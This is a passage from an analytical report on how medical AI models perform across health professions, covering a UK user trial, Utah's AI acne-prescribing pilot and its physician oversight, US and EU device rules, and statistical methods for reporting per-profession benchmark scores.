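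The trial had 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom. Each read short descriptions of medical problems, from a set of ten written by doctors, and imagined being the patient. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

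When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition.

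The loss was therefore about 60 points for identifying the condition and 12 for deciding what to do. The second loss is smaller partly because the models weren't very good at that task to begin with. It matters more to patients, though, because they can get to hospital in time without knowing what disease they have.

Some participants didn't give the model all the relevant symptoms. In most conversations the model's replies mentioned a relevant condition, but participants often left it out of their final answer. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

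Bean and colleagues also used language models to simulate patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, so a test that uses them, such as MedRoundsQA, probably understates the problem. Scores on examination questions didn't predict how the real people would do either.

The participants weren't ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or pay more attention to the answer. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions before giving advice, but a higher examination score wouldn't show that they do. For the same reason, nobody can estimate patients' results by scaling down the 70.6% above. A dentist using a model would probably lose less of its accuracy than the participants did, because dentists know which findings matter, but this trial tested only the public.

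### Spotting errors in an unfamiliar specialty

People may find a model's errors harder to notice in some specialties than in others. Most adults have had many colds and would doubt advice to treat one with surgery. Few know what the axis in their glasses prescription should be, or that two Chinese herbs with almost the same name come from different plants, one of which can cause kidney failure. Patients without this knowledge can judge an answer only by how confident and well written it sounds.

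This is an inference, because Bean and colleagues did not compare specialties and no trial appears to have tested whether patients miss more errors in dentistry, optometry or TCM than in general medicine. Patients might even miss fewer errors in these fields, if people who know they know nothing about a subject are quicker to ask a professional. But if the inference is right, models make the most errors in some of the subjects where patients are least able to catch them.

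A trial could settle the question fairly cheaply. Researchers would give participants both correct and incorrect answers about colds, teeth, lenses and herbs, and count how many incorrect answers participants accepted in each subject.

### Permission for one task: acne in Utah

One way to limit these risks is to let an AI system do a single task, and only for certain patients and treatments. Utah did this in October 2026 with a system from Nolla Health that can issue a first prescription for acne without a visit to a doctor.

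The pilot's legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with the company and the agency that licenses health professionals. It suspends certain state rules for 12 months, and only for the service the company proposed. Any change to the proposal needs written approval from all parties. The company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for medical harm the system causes. The agreement also states that it is not an endorsement by the state.

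The task is narrow. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and those with severe acne or a known reason to avoid the drugs.

Patients fill in basic health information and upload photographs of their face taken in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system can then choose only from approved treatments. Asking every patient the same questions should prevent some of the omissions that Bean and colleagues saw in open conversation, but not all, since a patient may not know that she is pregnant.

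Physicians check the system's work less closely as the pilot goes on. Bruce (2026) describes three stages in the Becker's Hospital Review article *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. Then, until the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

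Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) puts 500 patients in the second stage alone, with daily reviews, so the last change would come after about the 600th patient. In the state's description, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly checks of at least 10% of cases. Under that description, the first stage ends only if there is at least 95% agreement between the system and physicians and the system has missed no patient it should have stopped.

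The second of these conditions is weaker than it sounds, because 100 patients are too few to show that such failures are rare. If the system makes no such mistake in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That limit may be low enough for mild acne creams, but it would be too high for blood thinners.

Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. Clinicians may agree more readily if they see a recommendation before deciding for themselves, and they and the system can agree on a treatment that doesn't work. It would be more informative to know how many patients' skin improved and how many had side effects. The state requires the company to report monthly, so some of this evidence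 may become public.

After a serious adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription. Patients can ask for a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any time.

### How an earlier pilot ran into trouble

Utah's caution stems partly from a dispute about a broader pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made and urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

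The pilot continued, but the state has since changed one of its conditions. Originally, Doctronic could move to lighter supervision for all drugs once it had filled 250 prescriptions in total, even if most were for one common type. Now each group of drugs has to reach 250 prescriptions separately, which is much like the case for breaking results down by profession. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can itself cause dangerous ones.

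Some critics object to the whole design of these pilots. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned in May that human review becomes intermittent once a system passes its first stage. Gong and colleagues go further, concluding from their review of medical benchmarks that nobody can currently justify letting models work autonomously in medicine. That conclusion is sound for a general model that answers any medical question, but less convincing for a system that picks one of a few creams for mild acne, where the worst likely outcome is irritated skin or a few wasted months.

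The pilot's success would therefore be no evidence that the same system could treat a gum infection. Nolla Health's adviser hopes to extend the service to patients from the age of 13 and mentions urinary infections and influenza as possible later uses. Each of these would need its own test. Utah has taken the same approach to other professions' work, approving a separate pilot with its own limits by Expect Fitness, whose system designs pelvic floor exercises for adult women. That pilot had not started by early October.

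### What US and EU rules require

Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla Health's system is a medical device under federal law, and whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to review it first. Utah says its pilots don't affect the FDA's authority, but that doesn't answer her questions.

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA judges a device's safety and effectiveness for the people it is intended for and under the conditions of use in its labelling. So evidence that a system helps dermatologists would not be enough if the company sold it to patients. But many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device with the same intended use, a route that often requires little new clinical evidence.

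The Act also exempts some decision-support software, but only if it advises health professionals who can check the basis for its recommendations themselves. Software that advises patients or analyses medical images does not qualify. Nolla Health's system advises patients, and it also analyses medical images if a photograph of acne counts as one. A program that gives a dentist written advice and its sources could qualify, so the FDA might never see evidence of how accurate that advice is.

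The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is more explicit. Manufacturers must state the device's intended purpose and show with clinical evidence that it works under normal conditions of that use. They must consider the intended users' knowledge and training, and a device for lay people must suit their skills. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment also needs approval from an independent body. The EU's AI Act will also require test data for high-risk systems to represent the people on whom the systems will be used, but this does not yet apply to medical devices.

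Usability tests can meet such requirements without revealing the kind of failure that Bean and colleagues found. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each main group of users. Tests of that size can reveal a confusing button, but they are far too small to measure whether people make better decisions with the software than without it.

Neither set of rules specifically requires a developer to report accuracy for each health profession. Both also depend on what the product is for. The developer of a general chatbot that makes no medical claims can usually avoid the device rules, even if millions of people ask it for dental advice. The products with the widest range of medical uses may therefore have the least evidence for any one use.

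### When the alternative is no practitioner

Restrictions also have drawbacks. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. Supporters of the Doctronic pilot made the same argument about rural areas, where doctors are scarce, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health charges $4.99 a month. A system that is usually right about mild acne may be a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise wait months for a dermatologist or go without treatment.

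The same can be true in dentistry and optometry. In a town with no dentist or optometrist, a model could prevent harm by explaining which painkillers are safe to combine, or that sudden loss of vision is an emergency. It would be unfair to compare the model with an experienced specialist if the patient can't see one.

Whether imperfect advice is better than none depends on how much harm the errors do. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *b* the benefit of right advice and *h* the harm of wrong advice, both compared with doing nothing. The model is better than no advice if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*. At the 70.6% calculated for the dental practice, the harm of a wrong answer must be less than 2.4 times the benefit of a right one. At 50%, roughly GPT-4's TCM score, the harm must be less than the benefit.

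The condition is easy to meet for a mild acne cream but may not be for a swollen jaw. Correct advice about the jaw might save a few days of pain, while false reassurance could let an infection spread to the airway. The average also doesn't show that the same model can be worth using for acne but not for a swollen jaw.

People who can use a chatbot can usually use a search engine too, so the chatbot should often be compared with search rather than with no advice. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models gave participants no advantage over the sources they would normally use. The case for using these systems to widen access is stronger where they provide something a search can't, such as a prescription, or where they help a nurse or community health worker who can examine the patient.

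The clinics with the fewest specialists may also have the least money and the poorest internet connections. They are more likely to depend on a small open-weight model running on an ordinary computer, and in dentistry these models have mostly scored lowest. These clinics would learn very little from a frontier model's result about what their patients would get.

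## How results for each profession should be reported

GPT-4 scored 82.35% on EMPEC's questions for public health specialists and 69.27% on its questions for dentists. Both scores have two decimal places, but the first is based on 17 questions and the second on 576. Readers have to work out these counts themselves, because Luo and colleagues report the scores only as percentages and don't state how many of the main test's 8,000 questions belong to each profession.

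### From percentages back to counts

The 8,000-question test keeps each profession's share of the full collection of 157,803 questions, so optometrists have 1,538 / 157,803 × 8,000, or about 78 questions. GPT-4's score of 64.10% therefore means it answered 50 correctly. A score of 100 out of 156 would give the same percentage but be considerably more certain, because it is based on twice as many questions. By the same calculation, public health specialists have 17 questions, of which GPT-4 answered 14 correctly.

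The Wilson interval is a good way to calculate a confidence interval from such counts. If *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 (the value for a 95% interval), then:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/(2*n*)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval runs from the centre minus the margin to the centre plus the margin. For optometrists:

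centre = (0.641 + 0.025) / 1.049 = 0.634

margin = 1.96 × √(0.00295 + 0.00016) / 1.049 = 0.104

GPT-4's true score in optometry could therefore be anywhere from about 53% to 74%. For public health specialists, the range is centred on 76.4% with a margin of 17.4 percentage points, so it runs from about 59% to 94%.

A simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is common but works badly for small groups of questions. For 14 correct answers out of 17, it gives an upper limit of just over 100%. If a model got all 17 right, the formula would give a margin of error of zero, which 17 questions can't justify. The Wilson interval for 17 out of 17 is 82% to 100%.

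| Profession | GPT-4's correct answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 516 of 574 | 90% | 87% to 92% |
| Public health specialist | 14 of 17 | 82% | 59% to 94% |
| Dentist | 399 of 576 | 69% | 65% to 73% |
| Optometrist | 50 of 78 | 64% | 53% to 74% |
| TCM practitioner | 304 of 607 | 50% | 46% to 54% |

GPT-4's scores on the physician and dentist questions differ by 21 points, with an interval of 16 to 25, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 scored about 8 points lower on the public health questions than on the physician questions, but the true difference could be anywhere from 31 points lower to 4 points higher.

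These intervals cover only the chance variation in which questions were included in the test, not wrong answer keys, contamination or a badly worded prompt. They are also calculated as if the questions were independent. EMPEC includes groups of questions about the same case, and a model that misunderstands the case may get several wrong at once, so the intervals should probably be somewhat wider. Asking the same questions repeatedly, as in the Australian optometry study, doesn't narrow them.

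### Comparing models on the same questions

Small groups of questions are just as much of a problem in newer benchmarks. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 639 open-ended questions based on published case reports. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score, at 56.0%. Only 14 questions were about dentistry. GPT-5.2 answered eight of them correctly (57.1%, interval 33% to 79%) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered four (28.6%, interval 12% to 55%). The intervals are wide and overlap, so the difference between the two models in dentistry is uncertain. The eight physicians who checked the questions specialised in internal medicine or children's medicine, so it is also uncertain whether a dentist would find the dental questions sound.

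When two models answer the same questions, McNemar's test can detect a difference between them even if their confidence intervals overlap. It uses only the questions that exactly one model got right, because a question that both got right or both got wrong doesn't show which is better. The test then calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if a coin toss had decided which model got each of those questions right.

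The evidence that GPT-5.2 did better is strongest if it answered the four questions Claude got right and four more. If the two models were equally accurate, all four of the questions on which they differed would favour the same model 12.5% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁴), well above the usual 5% threshold. The evidence is weaker if Claude was right on some questions that GPT-5.2 missed. With 14 questions, one model would have to lead by at least six, or 43 percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant.

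The published percentages are often not enough for this test. On EMPEC's optometry questions, GPT-4 got ten more right than Qwen1.5-70B. That lead could have come about in many ways:

| Only GPT-4 right | Only Qwen1.5-70B right | Chance of a split this uneven if the models were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 4.1% |
| 20 | 10 | 9.9% |

Researchers should therefore publish each model's answer to each question, so that anyone can make the comparison, even for pairs of models the researchers didn't compare.

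*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* is a good example of restrained reporting. It compared five chatbots on the same 61 questions about a common vaginal infection. A paired analysis found no overall difference in safety, but every chatbot gave some unsafe or potentially misleading answers. The paper states that these results don't establish a stable ranking or show that the chatbots are equally safe. This caution is justified because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

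### Twenty professions, twenty chances of a false alarm

Suppose two models are equally good in all twenty professions. If researchers compare them in each profession at the 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. EMPEC's 17 models form 136 pairs, so comparing every pair in every profession would take 2,720 tests.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For twenty professions, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%. In the optometry example, a split of ten to zero would still meet that threshold, but fifteen to five would not.

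This correction makes real differences easier to miss, which can be worse than a false alarm when the subject is safety. A sensible compromise is to claim that a model is better or worse in a profession only when the difference meets the corrected threshold, and to list weaker signs of trouble for retesting.

The lowest score in a table needs the same caution, because when there are many professions, the lowest is often partly due to bad luck. GPT-5.2's lowest score on the case-report questions was in neurology, where it got four of 17 right. If its true accuracy there were 56%, the same as its overall accuracy, the chance of getting four or fewer right would be about 0.7%. But Lee and colleagues report eleven specialties, and multiplying by eleven to account for picking the lowest gives almost 8%.

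Neurology was also the lowest-scoring specialty for eight of the nine models. All nine answered the same 17 questions, so this result is good evidence that those questions are hard but much weaker evidence that models are bad at neurology. Testing the same models on another 17 neurology questions would be more informative than testing another nine models on the same questions.

### Borrowing information from other professions

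For small professions, partial pooling often gives a better estimate than the raw score. It draws each profession's score towards the average for all professions, and it draws small groups further than large ones. One simple version adds some imaginary questions to each profession, which the model answers at its average rate:

pooled estimate = (correct answers + *m* × average score) / (questions + *m*)

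The value of *m* depends on how much the professions really differ. If they hardly differ, a small group's unusual score is probably luck and *m* should be large. GPT-4's true scores on EMPEC seem to vary between professions with a standard deviation of about nine points, which makes *m* roughly 20. With the macro average of 75.25%, the estimates are:

| Profession | Raw score | Pooled estimate |
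|---|---|---|
| Public health specialist | 82.4% | (14 + 15.05) / 37 = 78.5% |
| Optometrist | 64.1% | (50 + 15.05) / 98 = 66.4% |
| TCM practitioner | 50.1% | (304 + 15.05) / 627 = 50.9% |

However, pooling can hide a real outlier, because it assumes that an unknown profession is probably much like the others. That assumption was false for TCM. If EMPEC had contained only 20 TCM questions and GPT-4 had got ten of them right, the pooled estimate would have been 25.05 / 40, or 62.6%. The larger test shows that the raw score of 50% would have been almost exactly right, and that pooling would have made the model look 12 points better than it was.

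A report should therefore never give a pooled estimate without the raw count beside it. Pooling only among similar professions can reduce the problem, but researchers should decide which professions are similar before they see the scores. Otherwise, they could choose whichever grouping makes their model look best.

### Naming the profession

A profession's English name is not enough to identify it, as the mislabelled Japanese examination for orthoptists showed. A report should give the country, the licence's exact name in the original language and in English, and the profession's code in the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08). The code is 2261 for dentists, 2267 for optometrists and 2230 for traditional and complementary medicine professionals.

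The code makes results easier to find and combine across countries, but it can't replace the licence. Orthoptists and optometrists share code 2267, so the code alone would not have exposed the mistake. Audiologists and speech therapists also share a code, 2266, although Taiwan examines them separately. The code for traditional medicine covers Taiwan's TCM practitioners and those of quite different traditions.

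### What belongs in the report

For each profession, a report should give at least the number of questions, the number of correct answers and the confidence interval. It should also give the micro and macro averages across professions and name the profession with the lowest score, with its interval. If the test comes from a licensing examination, the report should state whether the model would have passed under the official rule, because a model can fail even if its average is higher than that of a model that passes. Any raw marks should appear with the maximum possible mark.

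A report that compares a model with humans should describe the people who were tested, because "licensed practitioners" could mean people answering in a hurry or people who had just revised for the examination. The pass rate is a poor substitute for their scores, but it is better than having no human comparison.

The dates of the questions help readers judge contamination if the report also says when the model's training data ends. The date of the test matters too, because companies change their models. The number of times the researchers asked each question also matters. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, which is about radiology, points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input.

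The report should state the language of the questions and, if they were translated, how. It should also give the number of questions left out for each profession and the reason. In dentistry, for example, a score based on 95% of an examination means something different from one based on 56%.

Reports should count unanswered questions separately because the way researchers treat them can change a score a great deal. For example, Claude Fable 5's score on the 30 clinician-reviewed dental questions is 80% if its five refusals count as wrong and 96% if they are excluded. Either figure is fair as long as readers know how the refusals were counted.

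Luo and colleagues write that unanswered questions counted as wrong, but they may not have followed this rule everywhere. GPT-4's 67.22% on the 2024 dental papers doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of the 425 questions they list, but it does match 285 out of 424. The scores for four other professions also fit only if one or two questions are missing. The effect is about half a point at most, so it doesn't change any conclusion, but a column of counts would have made the discrepancy visible.

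Each profession's results should include at least two figures on the model's confidence, one for calibration and one for discrimination. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends that studies of medical prediction models report both, with confidence intervals. For a language model answering questions, discrimination means how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Small professions will rarely have enough questions for a full calibration curve, but a count such as "41 of the 46 answers given with at least 90% confidence were right" (an invented example) would still be useful.

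When a test asks a model to write advice, the report should give the number of harmful answers at each level of severity and identify who graded them. Multiple-choice tests can't provide these counts, so a report on one should state that harm wasn't measured. Otherwise, readers may assume that the missing figure means there was little harm.

### What existing guidelines ask for

Two recent guidelines cover part of this list. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items for health studies that develop or test language models. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) has 12 items for studies of chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice. An examination benchmark fits better under TRIPOD-LLM.

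| What to report | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each profession | No | No |
| Confidence intervals | No | No, only the statistical methods |
| Official pass rule | No | No, only a definition of success |
| Human reference | Yes, if there is one | Any comparator |
| Dates of the questions | Yes | No |
| Date of the test | For closed models | Yes, with city and country |
| Language | Yes | Yes, in its diagram |
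| Questions left out | Yes, with reasons | No |
| Unanswered questions | As missing data | Yes, as a count in its diagram |
| Calibration | No | No |
| Harm | No | Yes, but not by severity |

Surprisingly, TRIPOD-LLM does not require confidence intervals, though an older guideline in the same family does. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, written mainly for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome, calls for performance to be reported "with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups". Its subgroups are groups of patients, such as women or older people, but the same requirement could easily apply to professions. Under the corresponding item in TRIPOD-LLM, researchers need only report performance on the measures chosen in advance, and under a separate item they discuss statistical uncertainty as a limitation. Gallifant and colleagues plan to update their guideline regularly,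 and restoring the older wording would be a small and worthwhile change.

CHART is stronger on what happened during the test. Researchers who follow it should publish the prompts and all of the chatbot's replies, explain how they chose the sample size, and describe how wrong answers differed from the reference. This guidance is needed because, of 137 earlier studies that the CHART Collaborative reviewed, fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the test or the number of prompts.

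Researchers follow reporting guidelines unevenly. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study of advice on mouth ulcers, used CHART and chose safety as its main outcome before it began. But *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies of kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM and found that many lacked details of their data and prompts, and few shared their code. Gong and colleagues could not fully assess the quality of ten of their 39 medical benchmarks because the papers left out too much information.

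Complete reporting also can't make studies comparable if their methods differ too much. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information* reviewed 16 studies of chatbots and could not combine their results, because the studies used different systems, prompts, comparisons and scoring methods. Neither guideline specifies which methods to use. A common set of questions for each profession would make studies easier to compare than a longer checklist would.

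### What AI developers publish

AI developers' own health evaluations are larger than most academic ones, but they are organised around physicians. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and according to Gong and colleagues, 262 physicians from 26 specialties developed its scoring criteria. OpenAI breaks the results down by theme, such as emergency referrals, rather than by profession.

Adding a dental score to HealthBench would not be enough if few of the conversations are about teeth, because the score would be imprecise. The overall score of 60% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so for a subset of 50 conversations, a hundredth of the total, it would be ten times as large, or about 13 points. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor based on clinicians' real chats, has only 525 items according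 to Lee and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, so any one profession's share must be small.

Some developers already have scores for each profession but don't publish them. The Solar Open 2 report, for example, gives a single KMMLU-Pro figure based on 14 licence scores. A table of those scores would have taken a few minutes to produce and would have shown how well the model does in dentistry.

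### A sample row

GPT-4's result in Taiwanese optometry would look like this:

| Profession | Model | Correct | 95% interval | Official pass rule | Human reference | Questions | Left out | Unanswered | Calibration | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optometrist, Taiwan, national licensing examination, ISCO-08 2267 | GPT-4 Turbo (0125), training data to December 2023, test date not given | 50 of 78 (64.1%) | 53% to 74% | Not applied | No scores; 22.66% of candidates passed in 2023 | Between 2011 and 2024, traditional Chinese, text only | Questions with images or tables, number not given | Counted as wrong, number not given | Not measured | Not measured |

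The figures for the model as a whole belong above the table: a micro average of 75.35%, a macro average of 75.25%, and a lowest score of 50.1%, for TCM practitioners (304 of 607, interval 46% to 54%).

The row's many gaps are useful to a reader. An optometrist can see that the score is uncertain by about ten points either way, that nobody knows how much of the examination is missing, and that the test does not measure whether the model gives dangerous advice. Luo and colleagues could have filled several of the gaps with data they already had.

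### Noise and cost

Dividing a benchmark into twenty parts makes each score less reliable than the overall score, especially when a part is small, as with the 17 public health questions. But a precise overall score doesn't make the model's ability in optometry any more certain. Even with an interval of 53% to 74%, an optometrist can tell that GPT-4 did worse in optometry than on the physicians' questions.

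If the interval is too wide to be useful, the report can give the count and leave that profession out of any ranking. Publishing results for every profession also makes it harder for a company to advertise only the one in which its model came first. For the same reason, researchers should fix the list of professions before the test. It is sensible to divide results by licence and no further, unless a subject within a licence is especially dangerous and has enough questions of its own.

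More even sampling would remove much of the noise in each profession's score. If Luo and colleagues had taken 400 questions from each of the 19 larger professions and all 337 for public health specialists, instead of sampling in proportion, the test would have had 7,937 questions. Every profession's score would have had a margin of error of about five points or less. The margin for the overall score, weighted back to the original proportions, would have risen only from 0.9 points to about 1.0. However, this would have left fewer optometry questions for training and none for public health.

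The same change would help Lee and colleagues' benchmark. Their collection contains 1,678 dental case reports, but they chose reports at random from all fields and got 14 dental questions. To check more questions, they would have needed more time from experts, preferably dentists.

The main expense is expert time for grading written advice for harm, since scoring multiple-choice answers by profession costs almost nothing once the questions are labelled. If two practitioners from each of twenty professions each graded 200 answers, at three minutes per answer, each would need ten hours and the whole project would take 400. A large AI company could afford that, but a small university group probably could not. A group with less money could start with the professions that prescribe drugs or herbs, where a wrong answer can do the most damage. Even if none of the 200 answers contained a severe error,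 the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 1.5%.
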